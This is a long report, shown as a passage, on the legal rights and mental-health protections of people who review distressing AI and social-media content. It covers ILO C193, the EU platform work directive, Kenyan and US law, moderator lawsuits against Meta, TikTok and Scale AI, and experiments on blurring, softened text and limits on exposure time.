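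Platforms often write into their contracts with workers abroad that the law of the platform's own country applies. Under Article 19 of the convention, the law of the country where the work is performed should "preferably" govern the worker's terms, unless national or international rules provide otherwise, and "taking into account the contractual arrangements". De Stefano reads this together with Article 21, which promises workers easy access to fair ways of settling disputes. He concludes that a platform can't rely on a clause that makes claims too expensive to pursue.

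A worker who is owed $50 can't reasonably bring a case on another continent, and "preferably" is a weak word for such an important rule. Employers' and workers' representatives negotiated Articles 15 and 19 in private, so courts will find little in the official record to help them interpret the compromise.

Article 24 requires each government to apply the convention to platforms and intermediaries operating in its territory, and to platform workers working there. A government that allows intermediaries must also decide which duties fall on them and which on the platform. This should stop a platform and a recruiter from each telling a distressed reviewer to ask the other for help. The AI developer can still avoid these duties, because a company that only orders the work is neither a platform nor an intermediary.

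### What researchers on data work asked for

Before the vote, *Data Work in the ILO Platform Labor Convention* (Salim Wagner, Miceli and colleagues, 2026) proposed five changes to the draft. Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labelers Association, was a co-author. None of the five changes is fully in the final text.

| Change requested | Final text |
|---|---|
| Mention mental health and psychosocial risks | Mentions only "health" |
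| Limit non-disclosure agreements | No limit |
| Count training, waiting and preparation as paid time | No rule |
| Extend human review to rejected tasks, including partly completed ones | Review only of unpaid sums due, suspension, deactivation and termination |
| Support work histories that move between platforms | A right to request personal data, but no transferable record |

Courts could still read C193 as covering mental health, even though the convention does not mention it. The researchers wanted C193 to align with Convention 155, the ILO's main convention on occupational safety, which defines health to include mental elements. But a labour ministry may write its rules with delivery riders in mind, requiring helmets and rest breaks and no protection for reviewers who read about child abuse. GIZ recommends health standards specific to high-risk data work, which would prevent this.

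There is a more serious gap in protection against secrecy agreements. Article 3 protects freedom of association, so an agreement that forbids reviewers to organise would conflict with it, but one that forbids them to describe a disturbing task to a journalist might not. Article 24 also requires governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, though De Stefano argues that this can't justify hiding what workers or inspectors need to know. A reviewer is unlikely to test that argument if failing would mean losing her account.

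Platforms could also abuse the wording on rejected tasks. If a red-teaming project pays nothing for failed attacks, the platform can say it owes no money and there is therefore nothing to review, even though the tester has read whatever the chatbot produced.

The ILO could deal with some of these gaps in a non-binding recommendation. Negotiators had planned one for C193 but ran out of time, according to Human Rights Watch. A recommendation could name psychosocial risks and give examples from data work without reopening the treaty.

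### When C193 can take effect

No government appears to have ratified C193 by early December 2026. It comes into force twelve months after the ILO registers two ratifications, so it can't do so before December 2027 unless two have gone unreported. A country that ratifies later will also have to wait twelve months.

Some workers' organisations are already pressing their governments. *Kenya platform workers demand fair treatment*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, describes how Kenyan data labellers and content moderators campaigned for the treaty before its adoption. In September, Mauritian unions met their labour minister to ask for ratification, according to *Mauritius*, a report by BWI, an international federation of building workers' unions.

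Every ILO member must submit the convention to its competent national authorities within twelve months, but members can decide not to ratify it. Even after ratification, a reviewer will usually need a national law before she can rely on the convention's rights, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins explains. That law could be much more specific than the convention, or it could change very little.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

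The EU adopted its directive in 2024. A directive sets out what member states' laws must achieve, and each state then has to write it into national law, a step called transposition. Like C193, this one covers online work and applies only to platforms that use automated systems. It covers platform work performed in the EU even if the platform is based elsewhere and has no European office.

The best-known rule in platform labour law is a rebuttable presumption of employment. If a reviewer shows facts that indicate control and direction under her country's law, the law treats her as an employee unless the platform proves that she isn't one (Alvarado Caycho, 2026, *EU Platform Work Directive*). This helps because the platform holds most of the evidence, such as records of how its software scores and ranks workers. For example, a reviewer can show a few messages about her quality score, and the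 platform then has to explain why they don't amount to control.

The presumption is weaker than the Commission first wanted. Member states could not agree on EU-wide criteria, so they left the details to national law. The same reviewer could therefore be an employee in one country and self-employed in another. The Irish lawyer whom Parekh and Bell quote expects platforms to rebut the presumption in many cases. Their firm, Littler, represents employers, but the prediction is plausible for reviewers who work only occasionally.

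The directive addresses mental health more directly than C193. Under Article 12, platforms must assess whether their automated systems create risks to workers' safety and health, including psychosocial risks, and take preventive measures. They may not use these systems in a way that puts undue pressure on workers or endangers their mental health. For example, if software keeps assigning conversations about suicide to a reviewer because they work quickly, the platform should identify that risk and change how it assigns the tasks.

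This duty covers only workers who have an employment relationship or whom the law presumes to have one, so it does not cover reviewers who are really self-employed. It also applies to the automated management, not the material being reviewed. EU employers must assess that material under a 1989 workplace safety directive, but that directive also mainly protects employees.

Some of the directive's rules on algorithms do protect the self-employed. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems monitor and evaluate them, and only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss them. The second rule is stronger than Article 15 of C193, which lets software close an account first and gives the worker a review afterwards.

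The directive also bans platforms from using automated systems to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state. A platform therefore can't monitor a reviewer's typing for signs of distress and drop her as unreliable, but it also can't use the same data to offer her a break. The ban still seems sensible, because reviewers would find it hard to check how the platform was using the data, and a person can ask them how they are.

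Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the 2 December 2026 deadline to implement the directive, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, reported that Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published draft laws.

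A worker generally can't enforce a directive against a private company if their country hasn't yet written it into national law. A reviewer in Milan can now use the new presumption, while one in Berlin has to rely on existing German law, which German judges should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for such delays, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistleblowers. These fines go to the EU budget and don't compensate workers whose accounts have been closed.

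### Contractors in the United States

American contractors have no comparable set of rights. Federal laws on the minimum wage, workplace safety and union organising protect employees. Contractors who agree among themselves to refuse low rates may even break competition law, which can treat them as businesses fixing prices.

Courts can decide that a supposed contractor is an employee, but the answer may depend on the law in question. For federal minimum wage and child labour law, they test whether the worker is economically dependent on the business. They consider who controls the work, whether the worker can increase her profit through her own business decisions, what she has invested, how permanent the arrangement is, how much skill the work takes and how central it is to the business. For the right to form a union, they use a narrower test that focuses more on control, so the same reviewer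 could be entitled to the minimum wage but have no right to organise.

California is stricter for many purposes. Its "ABC test" presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade in the same kind of work. A company that sells ratings of chatbot answers would struggle to prove the second condition because its reviewers produce what it sells, though it might reply that its real business is running a marketplace.

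In the United States, winning employee status would help reviewers claim overtime but would do little to protect them from distressing material, such as descriptions of abuse. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to remove recognised hazards that are likely to cause "death or serious physical harm", a standard that trauma from reading does not easily meet. Many states also restrict workers' compensation for mental illness without a physical injury.

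US federal law also gives contractors no general right to an explanation when software closes their account. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. C193 is unlikely to change federal law soon, since the United States voted against it and has ratified few ILO conventions.

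### A reviewer in Kenya

Suppose Achieng works from her flat in Nairobi, rating a chatbot's answers to people who harm themselves. An American developer orders the ratings through an American platform. Her contract classifies her as an independent contractor and requires disputes to be arbitrated in San Francisco under Californian law. One week she skips the most graphic conversations, and the platform's software suspends her account with $90 still unpaid.

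C193 does not protect a reviewer working in Kenya, because it is not in force and Kenya has not ratified it. The EU directive doesn't cover her either, since she works outside the EU. If she did the same tasks for the same platform in Milan, she could use the Italian rules.

US employment law offers little more. The federal minimum wage and child labour rules do not apply to work done abroad, and the federal safety law covers workplaces in the United States. The contract's choice of Californian law may let her claim the $90 as a debt, but arbitration in San Francisco would cost far more than that. That choice of law would not normally extend California's employment protections to work done entirely in Kenya.

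Kenyan law is Achieng's best chance of protection. According to Global Compact Kenya, the local network of a UN business initiative, Kenya last comprehensively revised its five core labour laws in 2007, and they do not account for platform work. Most digital workers count as independent contractors, but Achieng could argue in a Kenyan court that the platform controls her work and is therefore her employer. Even if she won, she might have to collect any award from a company with no office or bank account in Kenya.

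Kenya's safety law also fits Achieng's situation badly, because it puts many of its duties on the occupier of the workplace. She works in her own flat, which makes her the occupier.

Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 may help Achieng more than labour laws do. It covers foreign companies that process the data of people in Kenya, whatever those people's employment status. It gives people rights against significant decisions made only by software, including the right to ask for a new decision. The platform could argue that its decision falls under an exception for decisions necessary to perform a contract. Even if Achieng got her account back, the Act would not limit how many conversations about self-harm she had to read.

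Now suppose an outsourcing firm employs her to do the same ratings in its Nairobi office. She would not need to prove that she was an employee, and Kenyan law would entitle her to the minimum wage, paid leave and protection from unfair dismissal. Her employer would have to assess risks in the office and could not order her back to work while an imminent or serious danger continued. An inspector could also visit the office.

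| Rules | Self-employed, through a US platform | Employee of a Nairobi outsourcing firm |
|---|---|---|
| C193 | Not yet; would cover her if Kenya ratified | Not yet; would cover her only if the work came through a platform |
| EU directive | No | No |
| US wage and safety law | No | No |
| Kenyan employment law | Only if a court reclassified her | Yes |
| Kenyan safety law | Little practical help at home | Yes, though its application to distressing text is uncertain |
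| Kenyan data protection law | Yes, for some automated decisions | Yes, for some automated decisions |

If Kenya ratified C193 and passed a good law to implement it, the self-employed Achieng would gain most. She could stop rating a dangerous conversation, ask for a written explanation of her suspension and demand a review of the unpaid $90. The law could also let her bring the claim in Nairobi. Kenya would still need a way to make a foreign platform comply, perhaps by requiring it to appoint a local representative before it recruits Kenyan workers.

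As an employee, Achieng has more legal rights, but she depends on a firm that may have closed by the time she needs it. A reviewer can become ill long after a project ends, and Sama was liquidating within five years of its work for OpenAI. The developer that ordered the ratings may have far more money, but none of the labour laws in the table clearly makes it responsible for her, whether or not she is an employee. To make the developer pay, she would probably have to persuade a court that it was also her employer, or that it owed her a duty of care even though it did not employ her.

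## Have courts held companies responsible for reviewers' injuries?

No court appears to have ruled, after a full trial, that a technology company must compensate reviewers for psychological injury. Facebook paid American moderators $52 million in a settlement, so no judge decided whether it had wronged them. A settlement binds only the people it covers and sets no precedent to guide later courts.

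| Case | Position by late 2026 | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators v Facebook, US | Closed | Settlement |
| Daniel Motaung v Sama and Meta, Kenya | No trial yet | Ruling on jurisdiction |
| About 185 moderators v Meta, Sama and Majorel, Kenya | No trial yet | Ruling on jurisdiction, temporary orders |
| Moderator's sick leave, Spain | Decided in 2024 | Finding that the illness was work-related |
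| Moderators v TikTok, US | One claim dismissed in 2023, outcome of the other unclear | Preliminary rulings |
| Data workers v Scale AI, US | No known ruling on harm | Allegations |
| 30 data workers v Meta and Sama, Kenya | Filed in 2026 | Allegations |

### What a claimant has to prove

In common-law countries such as the United States, Kenya and Australia, people injured at work usually sue for negligence. The claimant must show that the company owed her a duty of reasonable care and breached it, that psychological injury was foreseeable, and that the breach caused her illness. She usually needs a diagnosis, because most courts don't award compensation for ordinary distress.

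The best guide to foreseeability is an Australian case, *Kozarov v Victoria* (2022). Zagi Kozarov, a solicitor, developed PTSD while working on sexual offence prosecutions, many involving children. Some High Court judges stressed that such work is obviously dangerous to mental health, so an employer has to act before anyone complains. By the same reasoning, a developer that offers its red-teamers counselling can't easily argue that it didn't expect them to need it.

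Causation is harder to prove, partly because it involves two questions, whether the work made the claimant ill and which company's work did so. The moderator whom Martinez-Sadurni and colleagues treated in Barcelona would have had good evidence on the first question, since her fears matched what she had watched. Someone who has rated violent text for three platforms would have more trouble showing which of them harmed her.

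The other question is whether reasonable care would have prevented the illness. An appeal court rejected Kozarov's claim because it doubted that she would have agreed to move to other work. The High Court disagreed and restored her award of A$435,000. Reviewers could face the same objection, since some of the Kenyans who labelled text for OpenAI wanted to keep the job.

A reviewer hired through an outsourcing firm also has to show why the client should pay. A client is not normally liable for a contractor's carelessness, but it can be liable for its own. If a developer sets a quota that leaves no time for breaks, the quota is the developer's decision, even if the outsourcing firm employs the reviewer. But this rule gives developers a reason to leave safety to the outsourcing firm, because they are harder to sue when they control less.

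American employees also generally can't sue their employer for negligence. In exchange, they get workers' compensation, which pays for injuries at work without proof of fault. Moderators who work for a contractor can still sue the client, because the client is not their employer. Meta's main defence in Kenya is that it never employed the moderators, but in the United States the same argument would deprive it of an employer's protection from negligence suits.

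### The Facebook settlement

Selena Scola, who moderated Facebook posts through a staffing firm, sued Facebook in California in September 2018. She and two other moderators alleged that Facebook had failed to protect them from psychological trauma and had ignored safety standards it had helped write. Facebook denied wrongdoing and said it required its contractors to provide psychological support.

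The two sides settled in 2020, and the court gave final approval in 2021. The settlement covered more than 14,000 people who had worked for Facebook's contractors in California, Arizona, Texas and Florida, according to Impact Fund's *Three Brave Content Moderators Take On Facebook On Behalf Of Thousands*, an account by one of their lawyers.

The $52 million figure for the settlement is more reliable than the $85 million that some accounts give. The moderators' lawyers used it both when they announced the deal and after the court approved it, and they had good reason to quote a larger sum if there was one. The higher figure might include an estimated value for the changes to working conditions, but there is no good evidence that Facebook paid moderators $85 million.

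Each moderator could receive $1,000 for medical screening (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *Scarred Facebook moderators to get $52M for mental health*). Anyone who wanted more had to submit a doctor's diagnosis by March 2022, and nobody could receive more than $50,000 (Top Class Actions, *Facebook Moderators $52M Class Action Settlement*). Paying $1,000 to each of 14,000 people would leave $38 million of the $52 million. If a quarter of them had qualified for further payments, they would have received about $11,000 each on average before legal fees, enough for a course of therapy but not to replace years of lost wages.

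The settlement also changed working conditions. Facebook had to make its contractors provide coaching with licensed mental health counsellors, and had to improve its review tools, according to the lawyers' press release, PR Newswire's *Facebook To Pay $52 Million To Class Of Content Moderators*. The Verge gave more detail in May 2020:

- Moderators who saw graphic material every day would get weekly individual coaching.
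- Anyone in a mental health crisis would see a counsellor within 24 hours.
- Contractors would offer monthly group sessions and screen applicants for emotional resilience.
- Videos would play silently and in black and white by default.
- Contractors would tell moderators how to report breaches of these standards to Facebook.

These conditions applied to all moderation for Facebook in the United States, so they also helped moderators who joined later, but they did not cover those in Nairobi. YouTube agreed to settle a similar American suit for $4.3 million in 2022, which suggests that the Facebook case had some influence even though it set no precedent.

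### The Kenyan cases

Daniel Motaung moved from South Africa to Nairobi in 2019 to work for Sama, which moderated Facebook posts for Meta. He sued both companies in May 2022. He alleges that misleading adverts for jobs such as "call centre agents" amounted to forced labour and human trafficking, that mental health support was inadequate, and that Sama dismissed him for trying to form a union. Doctors had diagnosed him with PTSD and severe depression. Besides compensation, he wants Sama's moderators to have the same health care and pay scale as Meta's own staff.

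Sama denies the allegations and says it dismissed Motaung for bullying and coercing colleagues. Meta says it was never his employer. His lawyers reply that Sama acted as Meta's agent, because Sama's moderators used Facebook's internal systems and Meta's software tracked their screen time, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*.

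In March 2023 a group of moderators that grew to about 185 brought a second case after Meta ended its moderation contract with Sama. They allege their redundancy was a sham and that Meta told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. They also complain of psychological strain and low pay, about $2.20 an hour when moderators elsewhere earned $18 to $20. The three companies deny the claims and say professionals looked after moderators' mental health.

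The moderators won early rulings in 2023. A judge treated Meta as their "true employer", partly because they used Facebook's software, and the court ordered the companies to provide psychiatric care and keep paying salaries. Nothias, a New York University researcher who reviewed the cases in 2026, reports that mediation then failed and that the court refused to hold Meta in contempt in December 2023. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *Checking on the Progress of Content Moderators in Africa* said Sama and Meta had violated the orders on salaries.

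Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it. Its lawyer told the Court of Appeal that the companies had no real or virtual presence in Kenya, so the Kenyan constitution did not bind them. The moderators' lawyer replied that Facebook had millions of Kenyan users, earned money from them and paid Kenya's digital service tax.

The court dismissed both of Meta's appeals in September 2024 (Kenya Law, *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others*, 2024). The judges held that whether Meta does business in Kenya is a question of fact, which needs evidence and a full hearing. Meta had not supported its applications with an affidavit. Courts should strike out a case before trial only if it is plainly hopeless, and these cases were not.

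The appeal ruling was an important win for the moderators, but the judges did not find that Meta had harmed them. They also left it to the trial to decide whether Meta employed the moderators, so the earlier description of Meta as their "true employer" doesn't settle the matter. The moderators' lawyer cited a 2005 Kenyan ruling that, she said, a company that assigns and supervises outsourced work can't escape liability when it harms a worker. The appeal judges did not rule on that argument. If the trial court accepts it, the decision could also matter for AI developers that use Kenyan reviewers.

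ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* reported that the 185 moderators want $1.6 billion, or more than $8 million each. Nothias gives the same figure for a separate suit, in which victims of ethnic violence in Ethiopia want Meta to create a restitution fund, so ABC News may have confused the two suits.

In February 2026 the labour court postponed rulings in both of the moderators' cases without setting a new date, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). The dispute was still open in November, when Ngugi (2026) reported in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, was calling for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing. If the moderators reach trial, psychiatric assessments of 144 claimants will support their case. But Sama is now being liquidated, so they may recover little unless the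 court also holds Meta responsible.

### Spain and Ghana

In January 2024 a labour court in Barcelona ruled that a content moderator's mental illness was a work accident, not an ordinary illness. He had reviewed Meta content for his employer, CCC Barcelona Digital Services, part of the outsourcing firm Telus. The judge found that stress at work was the only trigger.

The classification matters because Spanish workers receive 75% of their reference pay from the day after a work accident, without having to prove that anyone was at fault. With an ordinary illness, they usually receive no statutory sick pay for the first three days, then 60% from the fourth day to the twentieth. If the employer broke safety rules, a further decision can increase work-accident benefits by 30% to 50%. The Barcelona ruling is the clearest judicial finding that moderation made someone ill, but it did not decide whether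 Meta had been negligent.

Telus laid off 2,062 workers in Barcelona in 2025 after Meta ended its contract. According to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026), a union sued in September 2026 over the dismissals rather than over injuries. It asked the court to cancel the layoffs, arguing that they were retaliation against workers who had exercised their rights.

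Meta's contractors also moved moderation to Ghana. The Guardian reported in April 2025 that lawyers were preparing claims for moderators in Accra who described depression, anxiety and insomnia. The moderators worked for Majorel, which is owned by the outsourcing firm Teleperformance. Teleperformance said it employed its own mental health professionals. No Ghanaian court appears to have ruled on the claims.

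### Lawsuits over AI work

In *Schuster v. Scale AI*, filed in a federal court in California in 2025, people who trained AI systems for Scale AI allege that the work gave them PTSD, depression and anxiety. Some say they had to talk for hours with an AI system about subjects such as suicide and child sexual assault, while it kept asking follow-up questions. They are suing for negligence and unfair competition, and their complaint also alleges moral injury, according to *Tasked with Troubling Content*, by the employment law firm Epstein Becker Green. Scale AI told TechCrunch in January 2025 that it warns workers about sensitive content, lets them opt out at any time and offers wellness programmes.

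This case is the most relevant to red-teamers because the claimants say they were harmed by taking part in the conversations as well as by reading them. A court would have to decide whether guilt over a simulated conversation is a foreseeable injury, with little research to draw on.

Another former Scale AI worker, Steve McKinney, alleges in a class action in San Francisco that the company misclassified workers as independent contractors. He says it promised $25 to $40 an hour and then used algorithms to reduce or deny pay (New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025)). Workers also sued Surge AI, another data company, over misclassification in 2025. No court appears to have ruled in any of these cases on whether the workers were harmed or misclassified.

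A win in one of the two Scale AI suits could weaken the other. Independent contractors can sue for negligence, while employees usually have to claim workers' compensation instead. If McKinney proved that Scale AI's workers were employees, the company could try to use that finding against the workers who say they were injured. But California makes an exception for employers that failed to insure their workers, so a company that bought no coverage because it classified everyone as a contractor might still face a negligence claim.

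A new Kenyan case also involves AI. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) reports that 30 former Sama workers sued Meta and Sama in August 2026 over training data that included footage from Meta's smart glasses. One says that everything he saw on his first day was sexual, and that when he protested, he was given a non-disclosure agreement to sign. The workers want the court to declare the agreement void and award them 100 million shillings each, which comes to 3 billion shillings, not the 3.6 billion in the headline. No court has tested their allegations.

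### Why cases stall

Many American contracts require workers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Ashley Velez moderated TikTok videos as an employee of Telus in Nevada, and her contract required arbitration. She sued TikTok and its owner ByteDance, but not Telus, alleging that strict quotas had put her mental health at risk.

TikTok had not signed Velez's contract with Telus but asked the court to enforce its arbitration clause. In 2023 Judge Vince Chhabria agreed, because her job at Telus was central to her claims and she could have sued Telus over the same facts. He dismissed her claims without ruling on whether TikTok had harmed her. ClassAction.org reported in *Class Action* that he also rejected her argument that the clause was unfair because Telus offered it on a take-it-or-leave-it basis.

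Chhabria let the other moderator, Reece Young, continue. He had said that once ByteDance controlled even one aspect of moderators' work, it had a duty to use reasonable care in that aspect, and that unreasonable productivity standards might breach that duty (Courthouse News' *TikTok wins bid to force arbitration in class action over workplace harms*). This is the most useful statement on duty in these cases, and it would readily apply to a developer that sets quotas for red-teamers. But it was a preliminary view of what the moderators could argue, not a finding that ByteDance had been careless. Arbitration makes such statements rarer, because arbitrators' decisions are usually private and don't bind anyone else.

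Non-disclosure agreements usually can't stop someone from giving evidence in court, but a worker who is afraid to describe her job may never find a lawyer or learn that colleagues have the same symptoms. One form in the new Kenyan case forbids workers to discuss the company for five years after they leave.

Subcontracting also splits the evidence. The outsourcing firm has the contract and the staff records, while the client may have the logs of what each reviewer saw. A claimant may need both sets of records to prove her case.

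Suing a foreign company can add years to a case. Motaung needed the Kenyan court's permission to deliver his claim to Meta in the United States and Ireland, and got it only in January 2024, 20 months after he filed the case. Nothias thinks Meta used disputes over jurisdiction to delay the case. Companies are entitled to contest jurisdiction, but a company with a large legal department can withstand delay much more easily than an unemployed moderator can.

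### Can lawsuits protect short-term workers?

Suppose a woman rates a chatbot's answers about self-harm for six weeks and develops panic attacks two months after the project ends. She needs $3,000 for therapy. Few lawyers would take such a small claim, and she might have to pay a doctor for a diagnosis before filing it. A class action could combine her claim with others, but arbitration clauses often forbid that. In the United States, she may have only two or three years to sue.

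Even if a claim succeeded, compensation would come late. Scola's case took almost three years to reach final approval, and the Kenyan moderators have waited longer without a trial. Abdelkadir and colleagues found more distress among former moderators than current ones. Many people may therefore need treatment when they no longer have an employer to provide it and have not yet been compensated.

The best argument for relying on lawsuits is that companies will take precautions if they expect to pay for injuries. The Facebook settlement shows that this can work, because one suit improved conditions for thousands of people who had never sued. But the threat is much weaker when workers leave after a few weeks, live abroad and have signed arbitration clauses, because a developer could reasonably expect most of them never to file a claim.

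A duty to prevent harm would suit short-term workers better, because it would apply from their first task. An inspector could order a platform to reduce daily exposure without waiting for anyone to fall ill or proving what caused their symptoms. The weakness is enforcement, because data-labelling firms won't fear an inspectorate that has never visited one. Lawsuits can help, because injured workers have a reason to pursue companies that inspectors ignore.

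The law should therefore impose the duty on developers as well as employers, and let injured workers sue when a company breaks it. It should also make companies record what each reviewer sees and give reviewers access to the record, which would make it easier to prove that the work caused their injuries. A small levy on distressing tasks could fund insurance for people whose contracts have ended, which would pay without proof of fault. A reviewer would still have to show that the work had made her ill, as the moderator in Barcelona did, but she could start treatment before anyone decided which company was to blame.

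## Which workplace protections reduce the harm?

Researchers have tested few of the protections that companies offer reviewers, and the best-known ones have done badly. In the largest experiments, blurring disturbing images or removing their colour did not make people feel better. The most promising measures limit how much each person has to see and let them stop without losing pay. There appear to be no trials of these measures, so the case for them rests on surveys of moderators and on fairness.

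### Removing the exposure

Companies should first eliminate unnecessary exposure to harmful material. *The People Behind the Screens*, a report by UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, gives two examples. At some companies, moderators who misjudged an item had to watch it again until they got it right. One team leader gave all the sexually explicit material to a single worker, who seemed to be the best at judging it.

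Some exposure to harmful material serves a purpose. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Anthropic had three people read each of 1,000 red-team conversations to measure how often they agreed about which attacks had succeeded. Using one reader per conversation would have cut the exposure by two-thirds but made that comparison impossible.

Companies can also let workers opt out of distressing subjects, but this protects them little if they are paid only per task. Suppose a reviewer earns $1 per conversation and can rate 15 an hour. If 12 of every 15 conversations available one evening concern self-harm, opting out of that subject cuts her pay from $15 an hour to $3. If she earned an hourly wage of $15 instead, she could skip those conversations without losing pay, and the developer would have to find someone else to read them.

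Two moderators told UNI Global Union that their software had a switch of this kind. When they used it, they often received few tasks or none, and the company treated them as inactive and did not pay them for that time.

### Blurring and greyscale

If someone has to look at an image, software can make it less vivid. Colour increases emotional arousal, so removing it should make a bloody picture easier to look at. Blurring hides details such as wounds and facial expressions. Facebook's moderators can choose either greyscale or blurring.

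Early results from altering images were mixed. In a 2019 experiment by Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan, real moderators reviewed normal images for two weeks and altered ones for the next two. The 76 who switched to greyscale reported more positive emotions afterwards. The 37 who switched to blurred images reported fewer, perhaps because the blur was frustrating to work with. Negative emotions did not change in either group. The moderators had seen both versions, so the greyscale group may have felt better partly because they expected to.

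In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by showing each person only one version of the images. They randomly assigned 309 Americans to judge 32 images in their original form, in greyscale or with a fixed blur. Most of the images were disturbing, and some showed dead bodies or torture. All three groups became more anxious and unhappy, by about the same amount.

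Participants then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came back to mind. Neither greyscale nor blurring reduced these intrusive memories. People who saw blurred images said they had tried hard to imagine the missing details, which may be why blurring did not help.

In a second experiment, 365 people chose which format to view, and 255 chose the original images, most often because they wanted to judge accurately. The 110 who chose altered images had just as many intrusive memories and became just as anxious as those who chose the originals. This is weaker evidence, because sensitive people may have been more likely to choose greyscale or a blur, which could hide a benefit. About two-thirds of those who chose greyscale nevertheless said it made the images less powerful, so a company that only asks workers whether a filter helps could easily conclude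 that it does.

The filters hardly affected accuracy. Of 14 images that clearly broke the rules, participants in the first experiment identified an average of 13.56 in the original format, 13.45 with a blur and 13.43 in greyscale. However, the researchers had picked images that nearly everyone could recognise in every format, and they excluded anyone who got more than three of them wrong, so the result is little evidence of how filters affect accuracy in difficult cases. Moderators told UNI Global Union that they had to turn blurring off when labelling images, because they could not see enough detail and their performance scores fell.

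A blur that workers can adjust may be better than a fixed one. Lewitzka and colleagues describe an experiment by Das and colleagues in which people who could change the blur on each image with a slider reported more positive emotions afterwards than people who saw the originals, while people with a fixed blur did not. The slider may have helped by giving its users a sense of control.

These findings all concern short-term effects, and most participants in Lewitzka's experiments had never worked as moderators. Greyscale could still help someone who looks at hundreds of images a day for a year. But if a filter makes no difference to people viewing 32 images, companies shouldn't rely on it as their main protection.

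### Softening text

Most AI reviewers read text, which upsets people through its meaning rather than its colours. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) built software that hides the name of the targeted group and rewords insults more mildly. Moderators can click to see the original words. The researchers had 80 people moderate comments for a fictional news site, using all, some or none of these features.

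Every group judged between 75% and 80% of the comments correctly, and people who saw milder wording caught slightly more of the hateful ones. In interviews, users said the software gave them time to prepare for the worst comments. Yet they finished the task just as tired and in as bad a mood as people who worked without it. Each group had only about 20 people, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

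The software may also cause problems for AI work, because people who used it rated the comments as less severe. A content moderator may only need to decide whether to remove a comment, but a labeller who trains a safety filter often has to grade how bad a passage is. If software has toned the passage down, the labeller may grade it too low, and the filter may learn to let similar passages through.

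### Imaginary bulletproof glass

Some guides for journalists recommend imagining a sheet of bulletproof glass between themselves and the screen. McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence of protection*, tested this on 202 people, who each judged 32 images, most of them disturbing. The researchers asked 100 of them to imagine very thick glass in front of each image and reminded them three times. The other 102 didn't get this instruction.

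| Average score | Imagined glass | No instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety before the task (6 to 24) | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| Anxiety after the task | 14.2 | 14.3 |
| Intrusive memories in five minutes | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| Vividness of those memories (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Distress from those memories (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 4.8 |

The glass exercise did not reduce anxiety, improve mood or make intrusive memories less frequent. The memories were less vivid, less unwanted and less intrusive, and the difference in vividness is unlikely to be due to chance, so the exercise may have had some effect. But the difference in distress was not statistically significant, and making the memory of a corpse slightly less vivid offers little protection.

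The 40 people who thought the glass had helped them became more anxious during the task than the 60 who didn't, with a rise of 6.2 points compared with 3.7. McDonough and colleagues suggest that the images upset these 40 people more and so gave them more reason to believe the exercise was working.

Other mental exercises might do better. In a review of 100 studies, taking a more distant view of something upsetting had a medium-sized effect on people's emotions, but the glass did not make participants feel any further from the images. Imagining the image moving away has reduced emotional reactions in the laboratory, so it would be worth testing on reviewers.

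### Limiting the time

UNI Global Union wants companies to limit exposure to "egregious" material to one hour a day and five hours a week. OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia run by the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), also recommends limiting exposure and alternating distressing tasks with neutral ones, but gives no number of hours. Neither cites a trial of such a limit.

The best evidence for a limit comes from surveys of moderators, which link daily exposure to distress. At one company, those who saw distressing material weekly or monthly scored about the same as those who saw it less often. This suggests days without distressing material might matter more than the length of each session. A worker who reads about torture for an hour every weekday would stay within the unions' limit and still be exposed every weekday. We don't know whether five one-hour sessions are better than two longer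 ones.

A daily limit on reading time also spreads exposure across more people without reducing the total. If one person now reads distressing passages for four hours a day, a one-hour limit means four people have to share the work. If each passage carries the same small risk, about as many people will become ill as before. The limit prevents illness only if later hours in the day do more damage than the first. It would still be fairer, because no one person would bear all the risk.

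Employers can easily undermine limits on hours by speeding up the work. A moderator in Tunisia told UNI Global Union that daily video targets had more than doubled in a year, so people watched at double or triple speed. The unions therefore want companies to drop productivity targets for the most disturbing material.

Workers also need breaks, but it isn't clear that companies should try to fill them. Scenic landscapes and baby animals reduced negative emotions in people labelling videos of car accidents, according to Park and colleagues. But in an experiment by Cook and colleagues, experienced moderators reported more stress after a similar treatment. The researchers thought that moderators who already had compassion fatigue might react badly to such pictures. Letting people do what they like during breaks avoids this risk.

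### Support during the job

The outsourcing firm TaskUs tries to teach its moderators to cope. During paid working time, therapists and coaches run sessions on themes such as calming the nervous system, teamwork and visual games. Savio and colleagues, who all worked for TaskUs, surveyed moderators in the programme every six months from May 2022 to November 2023. Attendance was between 80% and 90%.

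Only 131 of the 311 moderators had all three measurements. Their average scores were:

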